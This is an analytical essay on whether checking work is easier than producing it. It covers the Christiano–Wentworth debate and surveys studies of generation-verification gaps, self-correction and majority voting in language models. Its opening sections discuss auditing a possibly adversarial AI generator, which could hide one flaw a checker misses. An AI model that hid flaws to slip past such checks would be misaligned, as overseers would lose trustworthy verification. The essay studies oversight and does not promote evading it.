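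On fraud, Christiano agreed that investigators miss a good deal of it, but said that a "meaningful probability of being caught" is what delegating work to AI requires. Suppose, to put numbers on this, that an auditor detects each fraud with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. A bookkeeper who commits 20 frauds then escapes every time with probability

$$0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$$

A one-in-five chance of being caught for each fraud should deter a bookkeeper who wants to keep the job. It is much less reassuring if the first fraud could ruin the company, since that fraud would probably go undetected. Christiano's standard therefore suits work made up of many steps, where no single step could be disastrous and the generator either has something to lose or is one its users can replace.

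Someone who writes their own program knows that nobody has hidden anything in it, which is one good reason to do a task yourself when there may be an adversary. This supports the redundancy claim if the user or a model they trust could write the program, because writing it may take less effort than checking a clever opponent's version. When the work is beyond the user and every model they trust, the threat of an adversary supports only the regress claim, because it makes their check less reliable and they still need the generator.

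### Flaws that nobody points out

Wentworth gave secure software as another example of something easier to write than to verify. Christiano agreed that certifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He attributed this almost entirely to the attacker's choice of where to attack. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness, so a defender has to examine every place it might be. But he said the defender can get help with the search. It is hard to tell whether code has a security problem but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, so an AI could search for problems and people could check its reports.

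This depends on the difference between showing that a flaw exists and showing that there is none. Congdon (2025) points out in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* that one failed test proves a program is wrong. Only tests covering every input, or a mathematical proof, would establish that it is right. The Facebook problem is lopsided in the same way. A list of 300 mutual friends proves that such a group exists, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that would prove in general that there isn't one.

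Another commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* pointed out the difficulty for Christiano. An AI names a problem, people fix it, and the AI names the next one, but the cycle never gives anyone grounds to believe that the code does exactly what they want. The commenter is right, and the point supports S2. It doesn't support R2, because a person who can't tell whether any flaws remain can't be expected to write flawless code.

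Christiano asked for a counterexample, a piece of software with a vulnerability that people would find really hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth answered that if such cases exist, people would mostly fail to notice them. Even when somebody presented one, it would be difficult to verify that it was a counterexample. So the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for obfuscated code, where programmers try to make their programs unreadable. He also mentioned juries, which he considers notoriously unreliable, and took this as a sign that one lawyer can expose a hole in another's argument without an ordinary person being able to confirm it. (Another commenter thought juries a poor test. The court may not explain the criteria clearly, or the jurors may ignore them.)

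Christiano replied that nobody needs to find a flaw that is literally impossible to see, because difficulty comes in degrees and people can measure it. He proposed several tests:

- Look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and for flaws that only an expert can evaluate.
- Ask people to construct such flaws. The worry is about what a slightly superhuman AI could find, so it matters whether skilled people can find any.
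- Use fields where the truth comes out in the end. If Alice claims that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the program.

He had already looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. He found that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. That contest is better evidence than the obfuscated code contest, because any sensible reviewer would reject obfuscated entries as unreadable. Christiano left the discussion at this point.

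His tests address Wentworth's worry about invisible counterexamples fairly well. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, we would expect many others that take an expert a hundred hours to confirm, and there would be evidence of those. But the tests start from a flaw that somebody has pointed out, so they don't measure how often nobody points one out, which was the other half of the problem.

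### Choosing the form of the evidence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that Wentworth had treated P ≠ NP unfairly. In the halting example, the checker receives only a program. Kosoy pointed out that P and NP classify problems and don't specify what kind of proof a solver must provide. If people can choose the form of the proof, checking is never harder than generating.

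Take any yes-or-no problem, and suppose an algorithm A solves it by generating proofs: for each instance, A either finds a proof that the answer is yes or correctly reports that none exists. The rules can then be changed so that every "proof" is a blank page. To check the blank page for a given instance, the checker runs A and approves if A finds a proof under the old rules. Checking under the new rules therefore takes exactly as much computation as generating did under the old ones. Kosoy regards this part as trivial. The substantial claim in P ≠ NP is that, for some problems, a better form of proof lets checking take far less computation than any method of generating.

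The halting problem does not contradict this, because no algorithm like A exists for it. Someone writing a one-line program that halts can choose one they already know will halt, whereas the checker has to decide whether whatever program it is given halts.

Another commenter's example shows how the difficulty of checking can depend on the evidence provided. A semiprime is the product of two primes. A generator can make one instantly by multiplying two 300-digit primes. A checker that receives only the product would have to factor it, which is hard enough that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. But if the checker also requires the two primes, which the generator already has, it can multiply them together and use a fast test to confirm that each is prime. Checkers can often make their task easier in this way, by rejecting any work that arrives without its evidence.

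With Kosoy's blank page, the verifier checks the work by doing it, which makes it the trivial checker that Blum and Kannan excluded with their rule about time. Her argument shows that checking never has to take more computation than doing the work, and when it takes just as much, the redundancy claim is true. The argument also requires an algorithm that is known to be correct. Running a second copy of an untrusted language model takes no more computation than running the first, but the two copies may agree only because they share an error.

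### Saying what one wants

The argument about proofs assumes that someone has already stated the problem. Wentworth returned to this in the discussion of a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Suppose he is building an app and pays a contractor to write part of it, and the contractor sends back a large piece of C code. He needs to know whether the code does what he wants and is free of security holes. Formal verification, which proves that a program meets a written specification, is meant to establish both. But in his experience, writing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to formalise it.

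Part of the effort that Wentworth describes is shrinking. Agrawal, Ringer and Brun (2023) wrote that verifying software often took significantly more effort than implementing it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification vastly cheaper, and models have since written very long Lean proofs. This makes it easier to prove that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to supply the specification. Agrawal and colleagues' tool, for example, searches for a proof only after a user has given it the theorem.

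The effort needed to write a specification depends on the task. One sentence is enough to specify a sorting program (the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order), while a fast sorting program is longer and much harder to get right. A full specification for a payroll program would have to cover overtime, sick leave, tax and mid-month job changes, so it would be nearly the program itself. A short partial specification, such as "no salary is negative", will catch only some errors. Wei notes that preparation can make checking easy, as when a coding site has a good set of tests ready for each exercise. The site can use the same tests on thousands of solutions, whereas Wentworth's customer would be writing them for one.

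So the redundancy claim does hold in the contractor example if the customer can write the code and if stating what they want in a form that a checker can use takes about as much work as writing it. A customer in that position may as well write the code themselves. Both conditions probably hold for a lot of small, fiddly programming work, including work that people now give to models.

Wentworth's other examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* don't meet the first condition. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find a flaw he hadn't known to look for when he bought it. He thinks people who delegate alignment research to AI would miss flaws in the same way. He may be right that buyers overlook a great deal, but a buyer who doesn't know what to look for in a refrigerator would build a far worse one. One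 commenter suggested that Wentworth was comparing the effort of making a simple thing with the effort of checking all possible things, whereas Christiano was comparing making and checking things of equal complexity.

Neither comparison covers Wentworth's refrigerator example. He says that he couldn't write down any test for which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, even with unlimited computing power. Another commenter replied that this puts the question outside complexity theory, because nobody has yet turned it into a problem that a computer could solve, even slowly. Neither a stronger checker nor a stronger generator would help him there.

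## The generation-verification gap in language models

The generation-verification gap is the increase in the share of right answers when a checker rejects some of a generator's answers. To measure it, researchers have the generator answer many questions, then use an answer key to compare the share of right answers before and after the check.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the gap a formal definition. Call the generator G and the checker C. Let J(G) be the average score of G's answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let J(G[C]) be the average after weighting each answer by C's verdict. In the simplest case an approved answer gets a weight of 1 and a rejected one a weight of 0. Then

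$$\text{gap}(G,C) = J(G[C]) - J(G)$$

A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point from any checker, however good. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each question x, it divides the gain by the distance between the generator's average score and a perfect score, and it then averages the results over all questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(G,C) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(G[C]) - J_x(G)}{1 - J_x(G)}\right]$$

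Suppose a generator answers one question 100 times and is right 60 times. The checker approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Of the 70 approved answers, 77% are right, up from 60% before checking, so the gap is 17 percentage points. A perfect checker would have gained 40 points, so the relative gap is 0.43.

On a harder question, the generator might get only 5 answers in 100 right. The same checker would then approve, on average, 4.5 right answers and 38 wrong ones, so under 11% of the approved answers would be right.

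The reason is easiest to see in odds. As before, p is the share of answers that are right and f the share of wrong answers that the checker approves. If it approves a share a of the right ones, the odds that an approved answer is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{f}$$

This checker multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for every question. That helps when the odds start at 60 to 40, but does little when they start at 5 to 95.

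| Right before the check | Right among approved answers | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.6% | 5.6 points | 0.06 |
| 60% | 77.1% | 17.1 points | 0.43 |
| 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 points | 0.54 |

For 77% of the approved answers to the hard question to be right, the checker would have to approve only 1.4% of wrong answers instead of 40%. Real checkers tend to get worse on hard questions, so checking helps least on the tasks where developers most need it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that as problems get harder, models approve fewer of the right answers and get no better at rejecting the wrong ones.

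### What a gap says about R2

The odds formula also shows that the gap is positive whenever a is larger than f, however slightly. A checker that approves 90% of right answers and 89% of wrong ones has a positive gap, but it is far from "good enough to catch the generator's errors", and R3 does not cover it.

When the same model writes and checks the answers, a gap can't refute R2, because the model wrote every right answer that it later approved. The gap does help answer the sceptical developer's question of why the AI didn't write the correct code in the first place. A single attempt is one sample from the many answers the model might have written, and the model's verdicts contain information about which of those are right.

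A gap between two different models can count against R2 if the weaker model picks out the stronger model's better answers but couldn't reliably produce answers as good itself.

Neither kind of gap resolves S2. Researchers measure gaps with an answer key, and the regress stops at that key. On tasks without a key, the user has to assume that the checker does as well as it did on tasks with one.

### Which models have a gap

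Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models from 2023 and 2024, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. The models had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. Most of the questions were mathematics problems, either school word problems or harder competition problems.

The smallest models had no gap. A Qwen-2 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a Llama-2 model with seven billion both solved some of the problems, but with nearly every checking method, the answers they approved were no better than the rest. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. With the most reliable checking methods, each doubling of computation added roughly the same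 amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap followed no such trend.

Some of that growth may come from how the relative gap is calculated. In the table above, the relative gap of an unchanged checker rises from 0.06 to 0.54 only because the generator gets more answers right. The trend therefore doesn't establish that larger models are better checkers. Song and colleagues found better evidence by pairing models of different sizes. When they kept the generator the same, larger checkers produced larger gaps.

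On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a generation-verification gap, even though completed grids are easy to check. Qwen-2's 72-billion-parameter version solved 9% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it approved were right. The seven-billion version solved 2% and had no gap, although models of about that size did have one on school mathematics. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but hardly any Sudoku, though this is a guess made after the fact. If it is right, how easy a task is to check in principle is a poor guide to whether a given model can check it.

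Models of every size showed almost no gap on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of 3,610 questions correctly, and checking improved this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this because, in their view, a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so asking it to check its answer adds nothing. If they are right, R2 is roughly true for questions of fact.

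A model with a gap can also train on the answers it approves. Song and colleagues tried this with four Qwen-1.5 models, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the largest model as in the smallest. By then, using the model's verdicts to select among its answers brought almost no improvement, as the redundancy claim would predict. But this happened because training had already improved the generator as much as the checker's verdicts could, and the errors that the checker approved remained.

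The training made the models more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to produce one in a great many attempts. They had probably been rejecting some rare right answers and settling on common wrong ones.

### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

In the same pairing experiment, Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they kept the checker fixed and made the generator larger. Zhou and colleagues investigated why by having each of 15 models check solutions from all 15. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks correct.

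This difference has a large effect on the odds that an approved solution is right. Even if the checker approved every right solution, its approval would multiply those odds by about 3.1 (1/0.32) for the weaker generator and about 1.2 (1/0.83) for the stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found that with strong generators the gain from checking never went much above 10 points. It made little difference whether the checker was GPT-4o or a far smaller model.

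Checking answers can still largely make up for a weaker generator. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters scored 10.3 points lower than one with 27 billion. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues also read the reasoning that the checkers wrote before their verdicts, and found that they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When the checkers rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time. Consistent with this, the correlation between a model's skill at solving and at checking was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. This is fairly good evidence that the redundancy claim describes how those models worked, though models may not use an easier way to check even if one exists.

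Newer models still gain from being checked, even by weaker ones. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of long command-line jobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and much weaker model, then compared the attempts and chose one. Single attempts succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the chosen attempts succeeded 86.5% of the time. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have raised the rate to 92.1%.

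Gemini 2.5 Flash could not have come close to 83% by itself, so this result counts against R2. The gain is modest, though, because 3.4 points on an 89-task benchmark is three more tasks. On MedAgentBench, which uses simulated patient records, the same method raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 70.2% to 73.3%.

The size of the gain depends on how the checker's scores are read. A model that scores an attempt from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each score, and the usual practice is to keep only the most probable one. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the scores, weighted by probability. In one task, the generator had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, it tested its query only on a new database. With the usual practice, the checker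 gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 comparisons. With averaged scores and a finer scale, it ranked the successful attempt higher in 77 of 100, which shows that rounding had hidden a difference the checker had detected.

Combining several kinds of check also helps. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2's largest model check answers in three ways, each of which produced a gain of between 2.1 and 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks raised the gain to 3.7 points. That is well short of the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the three checks often missed the same errors.

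### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that researchers have been using one name for several different gaps. A factual gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. Computational gaps arise on problems such as Sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists when many people can tell that Shakespeare wrote well but very few can write like him. The paper studies factual gaps because nobody can measure aesthetic gaps objectively and computational gaps are hard to trace back to particular training data.

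The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained eight open models, from four families, on ten paraphrases of each fact. At intervals during training, they asked each model to supply the answer ("What is the cure?") and to check a proposed one ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). Every model learned to check before it learned to answer. For a while, a model could check a fact with accuracy well above chance but hardly ever produce it, which directly contradicts R2. With more training, the gap usually closed.

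When the models later trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

Davidson and colleagues then rewrote all the training sentences with a new answer. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but as checkers they approved both the new and old answers. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training sentences included no statement that the old answer had become false, and real-world updates seldom include one either. A checker in this state would approve an out-of-date answer that it would no longer give.

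To see whether commercial models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on three subjects that the web covers to very different degrees: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither answer questions about the most obscure facts nor check the answers, could do both for well-covered facts, and were better at checking than answering for those in between. They also showed traces of the multi-verse state. When asked which song held a given position in the American charts in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that had held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

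Their headline numbers need some care, because their gap is not Song and colleagues' gap. They subtract a model's accuracy at answering from its accuracy at checking. Averaged over the three subjects, the largest GPT 5.4 model answered 45% of questions correctly and got 73% of checks right, a gap of 28 points. But a coin gets half of all checks right and almost never produces a basketball score. Suppose a model simply knew 45% of the facts and tossed a coin whenever it had to check one of the others. It would get

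$$45\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 55\% = 72.5\%$$

of the checks right. The same calculation for the largest Gemini 3 model, which answered 65% correctly, predicts 82.5%, and the measured figure was 83%. So the averages are no evidence that these models recognise facts they can't recall.

The evidence for a gap is stronger for particular periods. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, which predicts 75% accuracy when checking scores. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, for an overall accuracy of 84%. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve their answers, but it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. It accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, and rejected 61% of false ones, down from 64%.

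This conflicts with the results of Song and colleagues, who found almost no gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts appeared often enough in the older models' training data for the gap to close. That is hard to believe, because those models got most of the questions wrong. More likely, the two groups asked their checkers to reject different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues made up the false answers, for instance by changing a basketball score by a few points. Song and colleagues used the models' own wrong answers, which a model is likely to accept because it has just produced them.

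*Verification Mirage* (2026) supports this explanation with a test on questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without being told which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers. Even after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how hard each error was to spot, the odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors.

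In the example with 60 right answers in 100, the checker approved 40% of the wrong ones. If it approved that share of other models' wrong answers, it would approve between 61% and 85% of its own. The gap would then shrink from 17 points to between 9 and 1. A checker from another company avoids this problem, but the two models can still make some of the same mistakes. In Davidson and colleagues' test, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false share-index prices about three times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

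### Answers that a model gives and then rejects

Models also make the opposite mistake and reject their own right answers. In September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 and then, asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false, replied "False". In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. A model that always approved its own answers would look perfectly consistent, so on some tasks they asked the model for a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, then had it judge them. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with its answers 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 95% on trivia to 52% on a task about staying in character.

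Agreement between a model's answer and its verdict on that answer carries some information about accuracy, although a model can give a wrong answer and then judge it correct. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, only on the cases where its answer and verdict agreed. Agreement rose from 60% to 93%, and both the answers and the verdicts became more accurate, even though the training didn't use an answer key.

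Some of the apparent disagreement is harmless. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question asking for the name of a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right, and a good checker should approve both, but a model will write the first far more often because it is the more common phrase. A low probability of writing an answer may only mean that people rarely phrase it that way. Such cases are not evidence against R2, because the model has found the answer and worded it differently.

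Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by comparing the probability of an answer y to a question x with the probability of the same words when there is no question:

$$\log P(y\mid x) - \log P(y)$$

The implicit reward models that Razin and colleagues studied use a similar ratio. On an instruction-following test, the correction raised the correlation between a model's answer scores and its verdicts from 0.16 to 0.44. On a coding test, it lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. A second version of the correction, in which the model is asked for wrong answers, raised it slightly on the coding test. So wording explains part of the disagreement, but much real inconsistency remains.

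### Better at solving than at refuting

Developers who use their strongest model as a checker rely on the reverse of R2, which is that a model that can do the work can also check it. Sinha, Goel and colleagues found a large exception in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025). They collected 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests, and asked models to find an input on which each program fails. A computer could confirm each failure by running the wrong program alongside a correct one.

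Judging by its contest rating, OpenAI's o3-mini could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. With the usual prompting methods, it found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the wrong programs. When Sinha and colleagues also gave it a correct program, the rate was only 9.3%. This is the reverse of the payroll case, because the model usually couldn't show where a program went wrong even when it had a correct one.

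The comparison is somewhat unfair to checking. Sinha and colleagues preferred wrong programs that had passed many tests, and removed those that random inputs could break, so they compared solving ordinary problems with finding unusually well-hidden errors. They also demanded proof of the error, which is harder than saying that a program looks wrong. And o3-mini dates from early 2025, so current models would probably do much better at both tasks. But a developer needs a second model for the errors that survive the obvious tests, and a model's skill at writing programs was a poor guide to whether it could find them.

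## A model checking its own answers: self-correction and majority voting

The objection looks strongest when one model both writes an answer and checks it. The redundancy claim is then trivially true, because the checker is the generator. The regress problem also looks more serious than usual, since a model that misread a question may well misread it again when it checks its answer, and again when it checks the check. Yet people do catch their own mistakes by rereading their work, and researchers hoped language models could do the same.

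### Revising without outside help

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. It could review and revise up to twice. It had no answer key, so it had to decide for itself whether its answer was right and when to stop.

After two rounds, every model was less accurate than before on every set of questions. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school word problems. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer on the word problems, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

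With an answer key to stop it at the right moment, GPT-3.5 had reached 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. But each question has five options, and the key gave the model up to two more tries at the 24.2% it had got wrong. Picking at random among the options not yet rejected would find the right one half the time, which gives

$$75.8\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 24.2\% = 87.9\%$$

So nearly all of that gain could have come from the key.

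Part of the damage in the experiments without an answer key came from the wording of the instructions. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked where to find a snake in tall grass. The model chose "field". When then told to find problems with this answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". When told only to verify the answer, it kept "field". With neutral instructions and the randomness in its output turned off, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.92% to 76.49% on the common-sense questions, a gain of seven right answers out of 1,221. This shows that revision need not do harm, but so small a gain is little reason to use it.

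### Finding an error and fixing it

Revision involves finding errors and correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two skills separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. They then asked five models to name the first wrong step in each solution, or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, but was right only 53% of the time. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

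Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the task. When they pointed to a random step instead, between 5% and 22% became right. Knowing the location helped, but some of the gain came from trying again, and most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model knew the location.

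Rewriting also spoiled some right answers, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still end correctly. If a model starts with accuracy p, and revision repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its new accuracy is

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)\,r$$

For one of the tasks, keeping track of objects that people swap, r was 43.9% and s was 6.7%. A model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is roughly 87%, though this is imprecise because the 6.7% is only three solutions out of 45. The more accurate the generator, the fewer right answers a reviser can spoil without lowering overall accuracy, which helps to explain why GPT-4's accuracy fell on word problems it nearly always solved.

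These models were better at producing answers than at finding the flaws in them, as o3-mini was with wrong programs. Given R2, one would expect the opposite. Tyen and colleagues also trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes. On four of the five tasks, it located them more often than the full-size model did, even though it hadn't been trained on the task being tested. Finding mistakes is therefore at least partly a separate skill, which developers can train without first building a better generator. The small model was still not accurate enough to make revision worthwhile.

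Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and agreed that finding the error was the obstacle. No major study, they concluded, had fairly shown models correcting themselves on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the same model. They found three conditions under which self-correction did work:

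- The answer is unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for instance, it can ask itself about each name separately.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside, such as the result of running a program.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or make corrections, often with more than 100,000 examples.

### What newer models do

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 do much of their self-correction before they answer. Developers train them to write out long reasoning, in which they often break off with a word such as "Wait" and try something else. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted such words in collections of training examples. The typical example had none in collections for ordinary models, but 30 and 170 in two collections that reasoning models had written.

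Tsui also tested 14 open models without this kind of training. He planted the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this difference. The word doesn't indicate what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to correct the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models could recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, including models without reasoning training.

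Planted errors are easier to correct than natural ones, though, because the model would usually not have made them. When Tsui presented models with their own errors as someone else's, they caught only between 4.3% and 10.8%. A habit of stopping to reconsider would help with the errors they caught, but the models may not know enough to correct the rest.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment on newer models, having them revise their answers without outside help, and most scores rose. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic task in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula is true. Like the other hard problems in NP, SAT is hard to solve but its solutions are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro rose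 from 97% to 100%.

Gains were much smaller where checking is hard. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of just over one percentage point. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. The blanket 2023 verdict that models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date, but the survey's first condition still describes where revision helps. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as majority voting, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

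### What a second look can add

Why, then, wasn't the model right the first time? A second look can add several things, but only some of them bring new information, meaning evidence from outside the model.

More computation gives a model no new information, but it can still help, because a model that answers at once may not have worked out what follows from things it knows. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it answered without reasoning first. A review in which it had to reason raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got when it reasoned step by step in its first answer. The redundancy claim is right about this case, since the user could have got the same benefit by asking for the reasoning at the start. Reasoning models are built to reason this way before they answer.

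A different question can be easier than the original one, as checking values in a SAT formula is easier than finding them. The new question need not add any information either, but its wording sometimes does. The request to find problems with the snake answer wrongly suggested that there were some. Huang and colleagues found a case where the hint helped. In an earlier study, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first instruction did not make clear that it had to use all of them, but the review instruction did, and revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first instruction, the model used 81.8% of the words in its first text, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%.

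More samples show the user how the model tends to answer, which a single answer may not, even though they add no new information about the world.

Only a tool or a test brings new information. Running a program shows what it does, and the model couldn't have had that evidence before its first attempt because there was no program to run. This is the best reply to the question of why the model wasn't right at once. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a search engine is different, since a model can usually consult it before answering. An experiment that allows searches only during revision attributes to revision the improvement that came from searching.

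### Voting without a judge

Self-consistency relies on more samples alone. Suppose that a question is yes-or-no and that the user takes the most common of a model's five independent answers, each right with probability p. The vote is right if at least three of them are. The general formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) then becomes

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers. If p is 0.6, they add up to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If p is 0.4, they add up to 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because it makes the more common outcome, here a wrong answer, even more common.

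A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much it gains from a vote. A model with a 60% chance of being right on every question gains eight points. Another model might always get the same 60% of the questions right and always make the same mistake on each of the others. Its average is also 60%, but its five answers to each question are identical, so it gains nothing.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote just by being the most common. Given enough samples, a model that is right 30% of the time will get the right answer by voting if its mistakes are scattered over dozens of wrong answers, but one that is right 45% of the time will get it wrong if it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways for a vote to go wrong. The most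 common answer in the sample may not be the one the model is most likely to give, or the model's most likely answer may be wrong. Taking more samples helps only with the first problem.

Majority voting can do better than more elaborate methods. Huang and colleagues compared it with debate among copies of one model, giving both methods the same number of responses. On school word problems, a version of GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with a single answer. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%. This is one old model on one set of problems, but it suggests that debate improved on the single answer because it used several responses rather than because the copies criticised one another.

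The same numbers count against R1. Voting nearly halved the error rate, from 23.3% to 11.8%, although the procedure had no way to identify correct answers. S2 holds up much better, because a user can't tell from the votes alone whether the model's most common answer to a question is right. For this reason, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

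### Training on agreement

Developers can also use the vote as a training signal. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This needs no answer key, so a model can train on the same questions it is asked to answer, as *TTRL* (2025) proposed.

If each round of training makes a single answer as accurate as the previous round's five-answer vote, the voting calculation suggests that accuracy on a yes-or-no question that starts at 60% will rise to 68%, 81%, 95% and 99.9% over four rounds, while accuracy that starts at 40% will fall to 32%, 19%, 5% and 0.1%. *Co-RL* (2026) similarly proves, for a more realistic model of training, that accuracy on a question with two possible answers rises if it starts above one half and falls if it starts below.

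When two answers start out nearly level, luck decides which one wins. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once the model gave one answer 95% of the time. In a simulated example, the answer that started second won 30% of the time, because it happened to come up more often in the first few samples. When Hwang and colleagues kept training on 1,792 decided questions, the model did not change its answer to any of them.

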